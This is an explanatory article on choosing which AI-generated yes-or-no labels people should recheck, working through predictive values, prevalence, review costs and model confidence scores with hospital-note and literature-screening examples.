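# Human review of AI predictions: when to check the predicted negatives, and how many

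## Yes-or-no labels from an AI model and the two ways they can be wrong

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that read and write text. People often use them to answer the same yes-or-no question about many documents, such as whether a patient's note mentions a diagnosis, whether a scientific paper belongs in a literature review, or whether an email bears on a lawsuit. Some of the answers are wrong. In human review of AI predictions, people reread some of the documents and correct the answers. Because people read slowly, the practical problem is choosing which documents they should reread.

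Suppose a hospital has 10,000 clinical notes, one per patient, and wants to find everyone with a deficiency anaemia (a shortage of healthy red blood cells, usually for want of iron or a vitamin). An LLM reads each note and answers yes or no. *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* (Goodman, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) measured the time and money needed for a similar task, which was to tell from 2,087 notes from two Maryland health systems whether each patient had recently lived in a nursing home or similar facility. A human reader needed 2.5 minutes per note, at $0.63 to $0.83 in wages. The LLM needed 4 to 6 seconds and $0.03. At those rates, the LLM would read the hospital's 10,000 notes for about $300, while staff would need about 417 hours, or ten weeks of one person's full-time work. If the hospital can spare 100 hours, its staff can reread 2,400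 notes.

### Four outcomes for every note

Suppose that 4,000 of the 10,000 patients really have the diagnosis, and that the model's label is yes for 70% of them and no for 95% of the other 6,000. Every note then falls into one of four groups.

| | Patient has the diagnosis | Patient does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model answers yes** | 2,800 true positives | 300 false positives | 3,100 predicted positives |
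| **Model answers no** | 1,200 false negatives | 5,700 true negatives | 6,900 predicted negatives |
| **Total** | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |

A note labeled "yes" is a predicted positive and a note labeled "no" is a predicted negative, whether or not the label is correct. False positives are wrong "yes" labels, which put 300 patients without the diagnosis on the hospital's list. False negatives are wrong "no" labels, which leave 1,200 patients with the diagnosis off it. Four out of five of the model's 1,500 mistakes are therefore false negatives.

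The example assumes that the model gives an answer for every note, but real models sometimes don't. At one of the two health systems that Goodman and colleagues studied, the model's safety filters blocked 3 of 1,020 notes because the text mentioned violence or self-harm. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025), a set of recommendations for testing LLMs on literature screening, advises passing such records to a person and counting them as predicted positives.

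Sorting notes into the two columns requires deciding who "has the diagnosis". Researchers use a reference standard for this, meaning the judgments they treat as true when they count errors, usually those of one or more human readers. The older name is "gold standard", which writers have been dropping because such standards are themselves open to doubt, as Trevethan (2017) explains in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*. When Goodman and colleagues went back to 41 notes that had counted as false positives at one site, they concluded that the model had been right about 35 of them and the human reader wrong. Counting those 35 as correct would raise the share of right answers among the model's "yes" labels at that site from 52% to about 93%. Similarly, *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* reports that 45 of the 83 apparent false positives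 from a newer model, GPT-5.2, looked valid on a second reading. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, a guide to document search in lawsuits, call the infallible standard a "convenient fiction". The 10,000-note example still assumes that the reference standard is always right, because its arithmetic depends on knowing which notes truly belong in each column.

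### The measures, and which of them a reviewer can use

All the usual measures of a yes-or-no classifier are ratios of numbers in the table above.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all records that are truly positive | 4,000 / 10,000 = 40% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of true positives that the model labels yes | 2,800 / 4,000 = 70% |
| Specificity | Share of true negatives that the model labels no | 5,700 / 6,000 = 95% |
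| Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision | Share of predicted positives that are truly positive | 2,800 / 3,100 = 90.3% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | Share of predicted negatives that are truly negative | 5,700 / 6,900 = 82.6% |
| False omission rate, or elusion | Share of predicted negatives that are truly positive (1 − NPV) | 1,200 / 6,900 = 17.4% |

In the rows for sensitivity and specificity, "true positives" and "true negatives" mean everyone who has or lacks the diagnosis, whether or not the model got them right. Some measures have two names because doctors tend to say sensitivity and PPV, while computer scientists say recall and precision. "Elusion" is a legal term, and lawyers use it a little more narrowly than it is used here. Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, the manual for a widely sold legal-review program, counts only predicted negatives that no person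 has yet coded.

Sensitivity and specificity each come from a column of the first table. They start from the truth and ask about the label. The predictive values each come from a row, so they start from the label and ask about the truth. In the notation of probability, where the vertical bar means "given that",

sensitivity = P(label yes | truly positive), but PPV = P(truly positive | label yes);

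specificity = P(label no | truly negative), but NPV = P(truly negative | label no).

A staff member who opens a note knows the model's label, and so its row in the table, but not whether the label is correct. She needs to know how often the labels in that row are wrong. Neither sensitivity nor specificity gives this rate, because sensitivity leaves out the 300 false positives and specificity leaves out the 1,200 false negatives.

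People often confuse the two. Logicians call this mistake confusion of the inverse, and Trevethan illustrates it with dogs: a dog very likely has four legs, but an animal with four legs is not very likely to be a dog. The hospital would make the same mistake if it heard that the model has 95% specificity and concluded that 95% of its "no" labels are right. That would mean 345 missed patients among the 6,900 predicted negatives, but there are actually 1,200.

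Shiu and Gatsonis (2008) observed in *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* that clinicians and patients need predictive values to make decisions, but most evaluations of medical tests concentrate on sensitivity and specificity. One reason they give is that sensitivity and specificity, unlike predictive values, do not in theory change with prevalence, which makes them convenient for comparing tests. In *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models*, an LLM had a sensitivity of 69.7%, almost the same as in the example, but its NPV was 99.6% because only about 1% of the possible labels were truly positive.

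Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is the measure most people use and probably the least useful. It is 85% in the example, but that figure doesn't show how the errors divide between false positives and false negatives. When positives are rare, accuracy can be misleading. Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed a test in which one small model rejected all 4,496 papers it was given, including the 172 relevant ones. Its accuracy was 96.17% and its specificity 100%. Two other models that found some of the relevant papers scored lower on both measures. Madeyski and colleagues recommend publishing all four counts, from which a reader can work out any measure. Six of the 27 other papers they examined on LLM screening did so.

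Whether the example is realistic depends on the task. In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) had 46 LLMs answer yes-or-no questions about 29 conditions in 380 hospital notes. The twelve best models had sensitivity between 61% and 79% and PPV between 65% and 83%, so the example's 70% sensitivity is about right and its 90% PPV is optimistic. Deficiency anaemia was present in 41% of the notes from their Boston hospital. However, the models were all released in 2024 or earlier, and the results are averages over the 29 conditions. The GPT and Claude models did far better on high blood pressure alone.

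False negatives do not always outnumber false positives. At the first of their two sites, Goodman and colleagues counted 21 false positives and only 2 false negatives, with a PPV of 78% and an NPV that rounds to 100%. A hospital with that model would have little reason to recheck the predicted negatives. Someone has to measure both predictive values for each task before deciding which predictions staff should review.

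### Ways to share out the checking

The table below shows how much staff time the main workflows would take at 2.5 minutes per note, and how many of the 1,500 errors reviewers could correct if they made no mistakes.

| Workflow | Notes to read | Staff time | Errors within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 hours | None |
| Review everything | 10,000 | 417 hours | All 1,500 |
| Only predicted positives | 3,100 | 129 hours | 300 false positives |
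| Only predicted negatives | 6,900 | 288 hours | 1,200 false negatives |
| Only uncertain cases | Depends on the cutoff | Depends on the cutoff | Errors among the uncertain cases |
| Random sample of 500 | 500 | 21 hours | About 75 of either kind |

Without review, the hospital would have a list of 3,100 patients and no way of knowing that the right number is 4,000. The model's output contains only the row totals of the first table, so the hospital can't see the errors until a person reads some notes.

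Full review finds them all, but staff spend the same 417 hours they would have spent without a model. Grossman and Cormack rule it out for large document collections on cost alone. It makes sense only where the aim is better labels rather than less work. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) distinguishes "human in the loop", where the AI screens first and a person reviews its work, from "AI in the loop", where a person has already judged every record and the AI serves as a second reader. Given how many human errors Goodman and colleagues found, a second reader at three cents a note may well be worth having, though it does not save any reading.

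Everything between those extremes is selective review, in which people check a chosen part of the labels. In the most familiar kind, they read only the predicted positives. Literature screening often works this way, since people will later read any paper the model lets through anyway. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues, 2026) measures the benefit as workload reduction, the share of records that nobody has to read. In the hospital's case that is 6,900 out of 10,000, or 69%. In one of the paper's tests, the model Qwen 2.5 cut 3,937 records to 32, a reduction of 99.2%, but lost 2 of the 18 eligible studies. Workload reduction counts every skipped record, whether or not it was safe to skip, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%.

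Lawyers call the process "filtered" when reviewers check the software's positives before handing them over and "unfiltered" when they don't. This difference can distort comparisons between tools. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) revisits a case study in which a generative AI tool reached 87.7% recall, against 64.4% for older software. Reviewers had filtered the older tool's output but not the new one's. Once both went through the same process, the differences in effectiveness nearly disappeared.

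The opposite approach, reading only the predicted negatives, suits a model whose "yes" is more reliable than its "no". *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance in Assessing Health Economic Study Quality* reports an extreme case, in which an LLM judged whether published studies met the items of a reporting checklist. It produced 1,682 true positives, 87 false positives, 537 true negatives and 554 false negatives. These counts give a PPV of 95% and an NPV of 49%, so about half of the model's "no" labels were wrong. The percentages are best treated as approximate, because the paper also gives a total of 2,067 agreements with the human ratings, while the counts imply 2,219. The "no" pile was also smaller, at 1,091 labels against 1,769, so there was less to check. The hospital's "no" pile, by contrast, is more than twice the size of its "yes" pile, and with 2,400 notes its staff cannot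 finish either pile.

Reviewers may prefer to read only the uncertain cases. Besides a label, a model can give each note a score from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely the note is to be positive. The label is "yes" if the score is at or above a classification threshold, often 0.5. Reviewers can read the notes that score just above or below that threshold, or they can read only the predicted negatives that score above a lower review cutoff and accept every "no" below the cutoff unread. Ideally the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of notes with a calibrated score of 0.2 are truly positive.

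Whether this beats reading at random depends on how well the measure of doubt picks out the errors. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) tested it on identifying which successive course of treatment a patient was receiving. In simulation, sending physicians the cases with the least support from their own earlier decisions on similar patients reduced the remaining error to 5% with 46% less review than random checking, and 28% less than selecting cases by the LLM's stated confidence. These figures imply that selecting by stated confidence took about a quarter less review than random checking, and that using the physicians' earlier decisions instead cut review by roughly as many percentage points again.

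An audit sample is a random sample of labels that would otherwise go unchecked, which people review to estimate the error rate rather than to correct every error. Reading 500 of the hospital's notes would correct some 75 errors and leave about 1,425 in place, but the hospital would then know roughly how many there were. Researchers increasingly report such checks. For *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review on software testing, people reread 207 of the records that a model had excluded and found one wrong exclusion, a false omission rate of 0.48%. Lawyers draw the same kind of sample from the "null set", the documents nobody reviewed, and ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* calls it an elusion sample. Some samples are very small. In *CT Ventricular Volume Reference Percentile Curves Using Automated nnU-Net Segmentation*, an LLM went through 210,761 clinical summaries,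 and people audited 100. Only 25 of those came from the more than 190,000 that the model had dismissed at the first step. Two of the 25 were wrong, but 25 summaries are far too few to judge the error rate in a group that large.

A team can combine workflows. In *Cybersecurity in Radio Frequency Technologies*, another literature review, the model could answer "yes", "no" or "maybe". People read all 104 "maybe" articles, then random samples of 150 "yes" articles and 300 "no" articles.

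## Which predictions to check when only the label is known

Many LLM tools return only "yes" or "no", without a score. The hospital then has two piles, 3,100 notes labelled yes and 6,900 labelled no, and time to reread 2,400. Some "no" labels are much less likely to be correct than others, but the staff can't tell which without a score, so they can only choose which pile to start on. If every error matters equally, they should start on the pile with the lower predictive value. Which pile that is depends on the model and on how common the diagnosis is.

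### How prevalence decides which label is less reliable

Bayes' theorem, the rule for turning P(label | truth) into P(truth | label), gives both predictive values from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

NPV = [specificity × (1 − prevalence)] / [specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence]

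The PPV formula divides the share of all notes that are true positives by the share labelled yes. For the hospital, these shares are 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28 and 0.28 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.31, which gives a PPV of 90.3%. Similarly, the NPV is the share that are true negatives divided by the share labelled no, or 0.57 / 0.69 = 82.6%.

Odds, the ratio of right to wrong labels in each pile, make it easier to find when PPV exceeds NPV.

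Odds that a "yes" is right = [sensitivity / (1 − specificity)] × [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)]

Odds that a "no" is right = [specificity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [(1 − prevalence) / prevalence]

Set the first greater than the second, gather the prevalence terms on the left, and take the square root. PPV exceeds NPV when

prevalence / (1 − prevalence) > √( [specificity × (1 − specificity)] / [sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)] )

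With 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the right-hand side is √(0.0475 / 0.21), or 0.476, which corresponds to a prevalence of about 32%. At that prevalence both predictive values are 87%. The hospital's prevalence is higher, at 40%, so its "no" labels are less reliable than its "yes" labels.

A number multiplied by one minus itself is largest at one half and shrinks towards zero at either end. A model with very high specificity and middling sensitivity therefore has a small number on top of the fraction and a large one below, and its crossing lies under 50%. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the crossing is at exactly 50%. If specificity is perfect, the crossing is at zero, and "no" is the less reliable label at any prevalence. (Anyone who already has the four counts can skip the formula: PPV exceeds NPV when true positives × false negatives is larger than false positives × true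 negatives.)

Now suppose the hospital uses the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, to look for a rarer condition that 5% of its patients have.

| | 40% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 2,800 | 350 |
| False positives | 300 | 475 |
| False negatives | 1,200 | 150 |
| True negatives | 5,700 | 9,025 |
| PPV | 90.3% | 42.4% |
| NPV | 82.6% | 98.4% |
| Positives read per error found | 10.3 | 1.7 |
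| Negatives read per error found | 5.8 | 61 |

The advice reverses. More than half of the "yes" labels are now wrong, and fewer than one in sixty of the "no" labels.

### How many labels staff must read to find one error

The last two rows of the table, 1 / (1 − PPV) and 1 / (1 − NPV), give the number of labels a person must read to find a mistake. Looareesuwan and colleagues use a related figure called the "number needed to read", which is 1 / PPV. It is the number of papers labelled yes that a person must read to find one that belongs in the review.

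At 40% prevalence, the hospital's staff would find about 417 missed patients if they used all 2,400 rereadings on predicted negatives, and about 232 false positives if they used them all on predicted positives. At 5% prevalence, they could reread all 825 positives in 34 hours and correct 475 errors. In the remaining time, they could reread 1,575 negatives and find about 26 more errors. If they reread only negatives, they would find 39 errors in the whole 100 hours.

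These totals count a missed patient and a false positive equally, although the two errors are not interchangeable. If staff at the original hospital read every negative without error, sensitivity would rise from 70% to 100%. If they read every positive instead, PPV would rise to 100%, but sensitivity would stay at 70% because none of the missed patients is among the positives. At 5% prevalence, reading the positives first is efficient but still leaves 150 patients unfound. For this reason, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, a literature review, did not let its models exclude papers without human review. The two models had a recall of 67.5% and 80%, and checking the papers they included would not have recovered the relevant ones they missed.

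One way round the problem is to lower the classification threshold, which turns the negatives most likely to be wrong into positives. This requires a score behind the label and someone who can change the threshold. Bonde, Lorenzen and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the utility of deep neural networks*, tried this with an older kind of language model that searched Danish hospital notes for wound infections after surgery. Of 2,080 operations, 48 had led to an infection. The published rates imply that the model flagged 38 operations at a threshold of 0.42, 29 of them correctly, and 68 at a threshold of 0.18, 41 of them correctly. The 30 extra cases therefore contained 12 of the 19 infections missed at the higher threshold, or one for every two and a half cases read. Staff checking the negatives at random would have read more than 100 cases, on average, for each infection they found. The lower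 threshold still missed seven infections. The paper puts sensitivity after human review at 90.7%, but people who read only flagged cases cannot raise it above 41 out of 48, or 85.4%.

To choose which pile to check, the hospital needs at least rough estimates of its own PPV and NPV. Values from another hospital are a poor guide if the condition was more or less common there. The hospital can estimate both directly by reading a few dozen notes from each pile. *CT Ventricular Volume Reference Percentile Curves Using Automated nnU-Net Segmentation* reports a small audit in which 43 of 50 predicted positives and 48 of 50 predicted negatives were right. This gives a PPV of 86% (95% confidence interval 74% to 93%) and an NPV of 96% (87% to 99%). The intervals overlap, so it is a little uncertain which value is higher. The paper also computes a sensitivity of 96% from the same 100 summaries, but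 that figure is unreliable. Half of the sample came from the predicted positives, which were at most about 4% of all the summaries, so missed cases had far too little weight.

### Published results on both sides of the crossing

In two studies from 2024, the models had similar sensitivity and specificity, but the studies differed in whether the positive or the negative predictive value was higher. Bains, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing emergency department charting*, had GPT-4 read 732 hospital discharge summaries and decide whether each patient's treatment called for a note documenting the repair of a laceration, or cut. Sensitivity was 77.3% and specificity was 94.6%. Kanzawa, Kurokawa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Role of GPT-4 and GPT-4o*, gave GPT-4o a radiologist's reports on 100 chest X-rays, five times over, and asked which patients needed further assessment.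 Sensitivity was 74.5% and specificity was 94.6%.

PPV and NPV are equal at a prevalence of 35% for the first model and 34% for the second. Lacerations needing a note made up 22% of the first sample, so "yes" was the less reliable label (PPV 80.3%, NPV 93.6%). Patients needing assessment made up 44% of the second sample, so "no" was less reliable there (PPV 91.6%, NPV 82.6%).

Both prevalences, however, reflect how the studies selected their data. Bains and colleagues used only summaries that contained the word "laceration", and they cite a national figure for lacerations of 8% of emergency visits. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same at 8% prevalence, PPV would drop to 55% and NPV would rise to 98%. Kanzawa and colleagues built their set from 50 normal and 50 abnormal images. In a clinic where 10% of reports needed follow-up, GPT-4o's PPV would be about 61% and its NPV about 97%,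 so staff there should start with the predicted positives rather than the predicted negatives.

When AI systems grade the answers of other AI systems, prevalence is often high because most of the answers are right. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an LLM judge marked GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. Human raters accepted 72% of the answers. The judge was too strict, marking some answers wrong that were factually consistent but underspecified. Its PPV, calculated from the published percentages, was 98.6% and its NPV was 71.5%. The table compares these results with those from *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance in Assessing Health Economic Study Quality*, the checklist study in which about half of the "no" labels were wrong according to the stricter of two human ratings. The NPV is much better under the more lenient rating, but "no" is still the less reliable label.

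| Task | Prevalence | Crossing | PPV | NPV | "Yes" labels read per error | "No" labels read per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laceration repairs, GPT-4 | 22% | 35% | 80.3% | 93.6% | 5 | 16 |
| Chest X-ray reports, GPT-4o | 44% | 34% | 91.6% | 82.6% | 12 | 6 |
| Grading legal answers | 72% | 33% | 98.6% | 71.5% | 69 | 4 |
| Reporting checklist, stricter rating | 78% | 45% | 95.1% | 49.2% | 20 | 2 |
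| Reporting checklist, lenient rating | 67% | 26% | 99.5% | 86.8% | 221 | 8 |

Literature screening is usually at the other extreme. In *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, three small models screened papers for three reviews. Their PPV never exceeded 17.7%, while their NPV was always above 99%.

Some papers report how the errors divide between false positives and false negatives but leave out the predictive values. That split doesn't show which label to recheck unless we also know how often the model gives each label. *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small LLMs as graders, reports that 60% to 65% of the three best judges' mistakes were accepting a wrong answer. If a judge had accepted two thirds of the answers, the accepted answers would contain a little under two thirds of its errors, and a reviewer would find errors at about the same rate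 in either group.

Because GPT-4o missed cases, Kanzawa and colleagues concluded that clinicians would still have to read every report, even though all of the misses were among the "no" answers, which made up 64% of the total. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) used the accuracy measured for each label to decide what reviewers should read first. FOLIO and MALLS are collections of English sentences paired with translations into first-order logic, a formal notation. About 42% of the translations that the team checked by hand were wrong. An LLM judged each translation with "yes", "no" or "?" and wrote a replacement unless it answered "yes". Across three models and three datasets, the resulting formula was right 93% of the time after "yes", 51% after "no" and 28% after "?". The team therefore had reviewers start with any output the software could not read, then check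 "?", "no" and "yes" in that order.

In simulation, a perfect reviewer following this order with the best model, Gemma 4, brought FOLIO to 90% accuracy after reading about 20% of the items. A reviewer reading the original dataset in random order had to read 76%. Part of that gain comes from the replacements, since a reviewer reading in random order had to read only 61% when the LLM had written the translations from scratch. The 51% is not an NPV, because a "no" could be right and the replacement wrong. In FOLIO, Gemma rejected only about 3% of the correct translations, so after a "no" the reviewers mostly had to check the model's repair. Brunello and colleagues advise anyone with a new model or dataset to confirm on a small sample that the model seldom rejects correct work.

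*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) describes the opposite policy. An LLM judged whether machine-written clinical text gave a patient a sensitive diagnosis, and a person labelled 300 of the texts without seeing its verdicts. Of the judge's 51 positive verdicts, 19 were wrong, and there were no false negatives. The team then reread the positive verdicts that rested on symptoms alone. It reversed 118 of 186 in the reference data and 890 of 1,084 in the models' output, or about one for every 1.6 labels read in the former and every 1.2 in the latter. Few review schemes find errors at such a high rate, and this one could be used only because the judge gave its evidence as well as its label. The team also changed 24 negative labels to positive, out of 29 that a software failure had left negative despite cited evidence of the diagnosis. The same failure had duplicated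 some records.

Proofreading radiology reports is an extreme case of low prevalence. If 1% of reports contain mistakes and specificity is 90%, even a very sensitive model raises about ten false alarms for every real mistake. Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, tested three designs on 1,000 real reports. A single prompt produced 12 correct flags and 179 false ones, a PPV of 0.063. Stripping out headers and other clutter first raised PPV to 0.079. Also having the model re-examine its flags in a separate step raised it to 0.159, with 14 correct flags and 74 false ones. Compared with the single prompt, this final design left radiologists less than half as many flagged reports to read and caught slightly more mistakes, although the difference between 12 and 14 could easily be due to chance.

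Kim and colleagues checked only the flagged reports, so nobody knows how many mistakes were in the unflagged ones. Their design still shows that a second automatic pass can do some of the checking of positives before a person gets involved. The result depends on the model, because PPV fell back to 0.081 when they replaced OpenAI's o3 with the smaller o4-mini.

### Why "no" is often the weaker answer, and how a prompt can change that

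A single sentence in the document is usually enough to support a positive prediction, but a correct negative depends on the whole document, including anything the writer only implied. In the checklist study, GPT-4o did well on items that authors tend to state outright in one place, such as which treatments a study compared. It did badly on whether a study considered effects on different social groups or involved patients in its design, which papers may mention obliquely or scatter over several paragraphs. On the stricter rating, its sensitivity for these two items was only 10% to 12%, with specificity near 100%. Some of the misses may have occurred because the team had not told the model to read the papers' supplementary files.

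Literature screening shows the same pattern. In *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*, a test on liver research, most of the missed studies had abstracts that did not clearly describe the methods or patients. The false positives contained the right keywords but failed one of the criteria. For instance, some studied how to prevent blood clots when the review was about treating existing ones. *Is Large Language Model-Assisted Citation Screening Feasible in a Scoping Review* attributes GPT-4 Turbo's low sensitivity on abstracts to its tendency to exclude studies whose eligibility was not explicit. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 did better on such abstracts. All of these models are old, so it is uncertain how large the effect is in current ones, and a stronger model may change where the two predictive values cross or which one is higher.

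The reference standard can also be wrong when the evidence is implicit. In 13 of the 37 cases where GPT-4 apparently missed a laceration repair, the summary recorded a cut but no repair. The human reader had inferred a repair, and this was judged to be a mistake on a second reading.

The wording of a question can instead bias a model toward "yes". The checklist item on background and objectives was so broad that GPT-4o answered "yes" for nearly every paper, with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity at or near zero. A team with 26 questions may therefore need to check the "no" labels for some and the "yes" labels for others. Predictive values averaged over all the questions would hide these differences.

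Deliberate changes to a prompt can have similar effects. Goodman and colleagues read their model's false positives and found, for example, that 6 of 21 concerned people in independent housing for the elderly, which does not count as a care facility. They then rewrote the prompt before using it at their second health system. When positives are rare, even a small gain in specificity can raise PPV considerably. At 5% prevalence, raising the specificity of the hospital's model from 95% to 97% would increase its PPV from 42% to 55% if sensitivity stayed the same.

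A new prompt could reverse the order of checking at the hospital. Suppose staff told the model to answer yes for any note with even a hint of anaemia, and this raised sensitivity to 90% and cut specificity to 85%. The crossing would move from 32% to 54%. At the hospital's 40% prevalence, PPV would be 80% and NPV 93%, so the staff should check the positives first. A team has to measure sensitivity and specificity again whenever it edits its prompt.

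Telling a model to be sceptical may not help. Brunello and colleagues tried one prompt that told the LLM to answer "?" if it had any doubt and another that told it to presume each translation wrong until it had searched for flaws and found none. Both were significantly worse than neutral prompts at putting the errors at the front of the queue, probably because they also put more of the correct translations there.

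### When the likeliest error is not the one to check first

So far every error has counted the same, and every review has cost the same and succeeded. Without those assumptions, staff should check negatives first if

(1 − NPV) × cost of a miss × chance that the reviewer catches it / cost of reviewing a negative

is greater than

(1 − PPV) × cost of a false positive × chance that the reviewer catches it / cost of reviewing a positive.

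Each side is the harm a reviewer can expect to prevent per dollar or per minute. If both kinds of review take the same money or time and are equally reliable, only the ratio of the two harms matters. At 40% prevalence, the hospital's negatives are wrong 1.8 times as often as its positives, so negatives come first unless a false positive does more than 1.8 times the harm of a miss. At 5% prevalence, the positives are wrong 35 times as often as the negatives, so negatives come first only if a miss is more than 35 times as harmful as a false positive.

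A ratio of 35 is plausible where a miss means an untreated cancer and a false positive means a phone call. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* points out that people generally treat misses as the worse error in literature screening, because someone will read the falsely included papers at the next stage anyway. For laceration notes the difference is smaller. Missing a note costs the hospital money, but Bains and colleagues worried that false alerts would lead clinicians to ignore the true ones.

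The time a check takes and the share of errors it catches can matter just as much. Suppose the hospital's model shows the sentence behind each "yes", so a reader can check it in one minute and catch 95% of the errors. A "no" has no such sentence, so checking it still takes 2.5 minutes, and the reader catches perhaps 80% of the misses. At 40% prevalence and with equal harms, a minute spent on positives now removes about 0.092 errors, compared with about 0.056 for a minute spent on negatives. Checking positives first is therefore better, even though they are more reliable, unless a miss does at least 1.7 times the harm of a false positive.

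Kim and colleagues estimated the labour cost of checking flagged reports, valuing a radiologist's time at $4.74 a minute. If each report takes one minute to check, the cost per real mistake found falls from about $75 with the single prompt to about $30 with the three-step design. They warn that the true saving may be smaller, because the flags that remain after the last step are the subtle ones and may take longer to judge.

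Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, apply the same reasoning to single answers instead of whole piles. They score each answer as

risk × repairability × impact / cost of review

where risk is the estimated chance that the answer is wrong, and repairability measures whether the available evidence makes the error easy to locate and leaves only one clear correction. A wrong number that a reviewer can look up in a cited table scores 1.0 for repairability. An answer that overstates the scope of a finding scores 0.09, because the evidence may show that it goes too far without showing what it should have said.

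The test used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, and a budget of 144 reviews. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by the full score detected errors almost equally well, since nearly all the answers each selected were wrong. But the risk ranking selected about 43 errors that could be repaired using the evidence, while the full score selected about 102. After the repairs, 88% of the wrong answers remained with the risk ranking and 72% with the full score.

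The experiment supports the principle better than it supports the formula. Park and colleagues planted the errors themselves and set the repairability and impact scores by hand for each type of error. When they raised the two components of repairability by 0.2 for every type, the advantage disappeared. The full score also left more of the serious harm uncorrected, because the worst errors in the test tended to be the hardest to repair. Weighted by severity, 67% of the error went unreviewed under the full score, compared with 55% under the risk ranking. In the run with a reported breakdown by error type, the full score sent none of the overstated claims to a reviewer.

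Yes-or-no labels are also easier to correct than written answers, because if a "no" is wrong, the correction is "yes". However, a reviewer can't check a label when the note doesn't contain the answer, such as a discharge summary that describes a cut but doesn't record whether anyone stitched it. The model may well be wrong about such a note, but rereading it won't help. The time would be better spent on a label that the text can confirm or refute, even if that label is less doubtful.

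## Ranking predicted negatives by the model's confidence

If the model gives each note a score, staff can sort the predicted negatives by score instead of drawing from them at random. Suppose the hospital's model estimated each patient's probability of having anaemia, and its 6,900 predicted negatives fell into four probability bands. The bands are invented, but together they contain the same 1,200 missed patients as before.

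| Score | Notes | Average score | Missed patients | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.49 | 900 | 0.38 | 450 | 50% |
| 0.10 to 0.29 | 1,500 | 0.18 | 375 | 25% |
| 0.01 to 0.09 | 2,000 | 0.04 | 200 | 10% |
| Below 0.01 | 2,500 | 0.00 | 175 | 7% |

If staff use their 2,400 rereadings on the top two bands, they find 825 missed patients, about twice the 417 they would find by reading negatives at random, but they never open the notes of the 175 missed patients in the bottom band. The value of a score therefore depends on how well it sorts the negatives and how many missed patients it leaves in the bottom band.

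### Five ways to turn a "no" into a score

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The usual prompt | The probability of "yes" relative to "no" | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | The usual prompt and a request for a probability | A number written by the model | A few words of output |
| Repeated runs | The same prompt, several times | The share of runs answering "yes" | One call per run |
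| Several models | The same prompt, sent to each model | The share of models answering "yes" | One call per model |
| A second check | The document, the question and the first answer | A verdict on that answer, or a probability that it is right | At least one call |

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token before choosing one. Software can read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the point where the answer belongs, then calculate a score by dividing the "yes" probability by the sum of the two. If "yes" has a probability of 0.12 and "no" has 0.80, the score is 0.12 / 0.92, or about 0.13.

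Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared several kinds of confidence score for six general-purpose LLMs that decided whether to flag each of about 1,400 items as harmful. Token probabilities best separated right answers from wrong ones for all six models. But when Hu swapped the letters standing for "flag" and "do not flag", the models' main error switched between over-flagging and under-flagging in 4 of 12 tests.

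Many models don't return these probabilities. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) lists OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI among the providers that do, but *MADRAG* (2026), a system for grading essays, had to use stated confidence instead for OpenAI's GPT-5. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) could get probabilities for only two of nine models. The probabilities can also cluster near 0 and 1. Those two models gave their chosen label a probability above 0.99 in 65% to 94% of cases.

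Any model can output a **stated confidence** as a number. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) sends a follow-up message asking for the probability that the model's guess is correct. That probability applies to whichever answer the model gave, so the score for a "no" is one minus the probability. A "no" with 95% confidence gets a score of 0.05. Without this subtraction, the most confident negatives would be at the front of the queue.

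The confidence scores that models write tend to be coarse. Across 25 combinations of model and dataset, Sun and colleagues found a median of six distinct confidence levels, and in the median combination 58% of cases shared the most common level. On one dataset GPT-4o-mini used only two levels, so a reviewer could split its "no" labels into at most two groups. Asking for three decimal places made the ranking worse in all six tests. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a way to get finer scores from models with visible token probabilities, by averaging over all ten digits the model could have written instead of using only the one it wrote.

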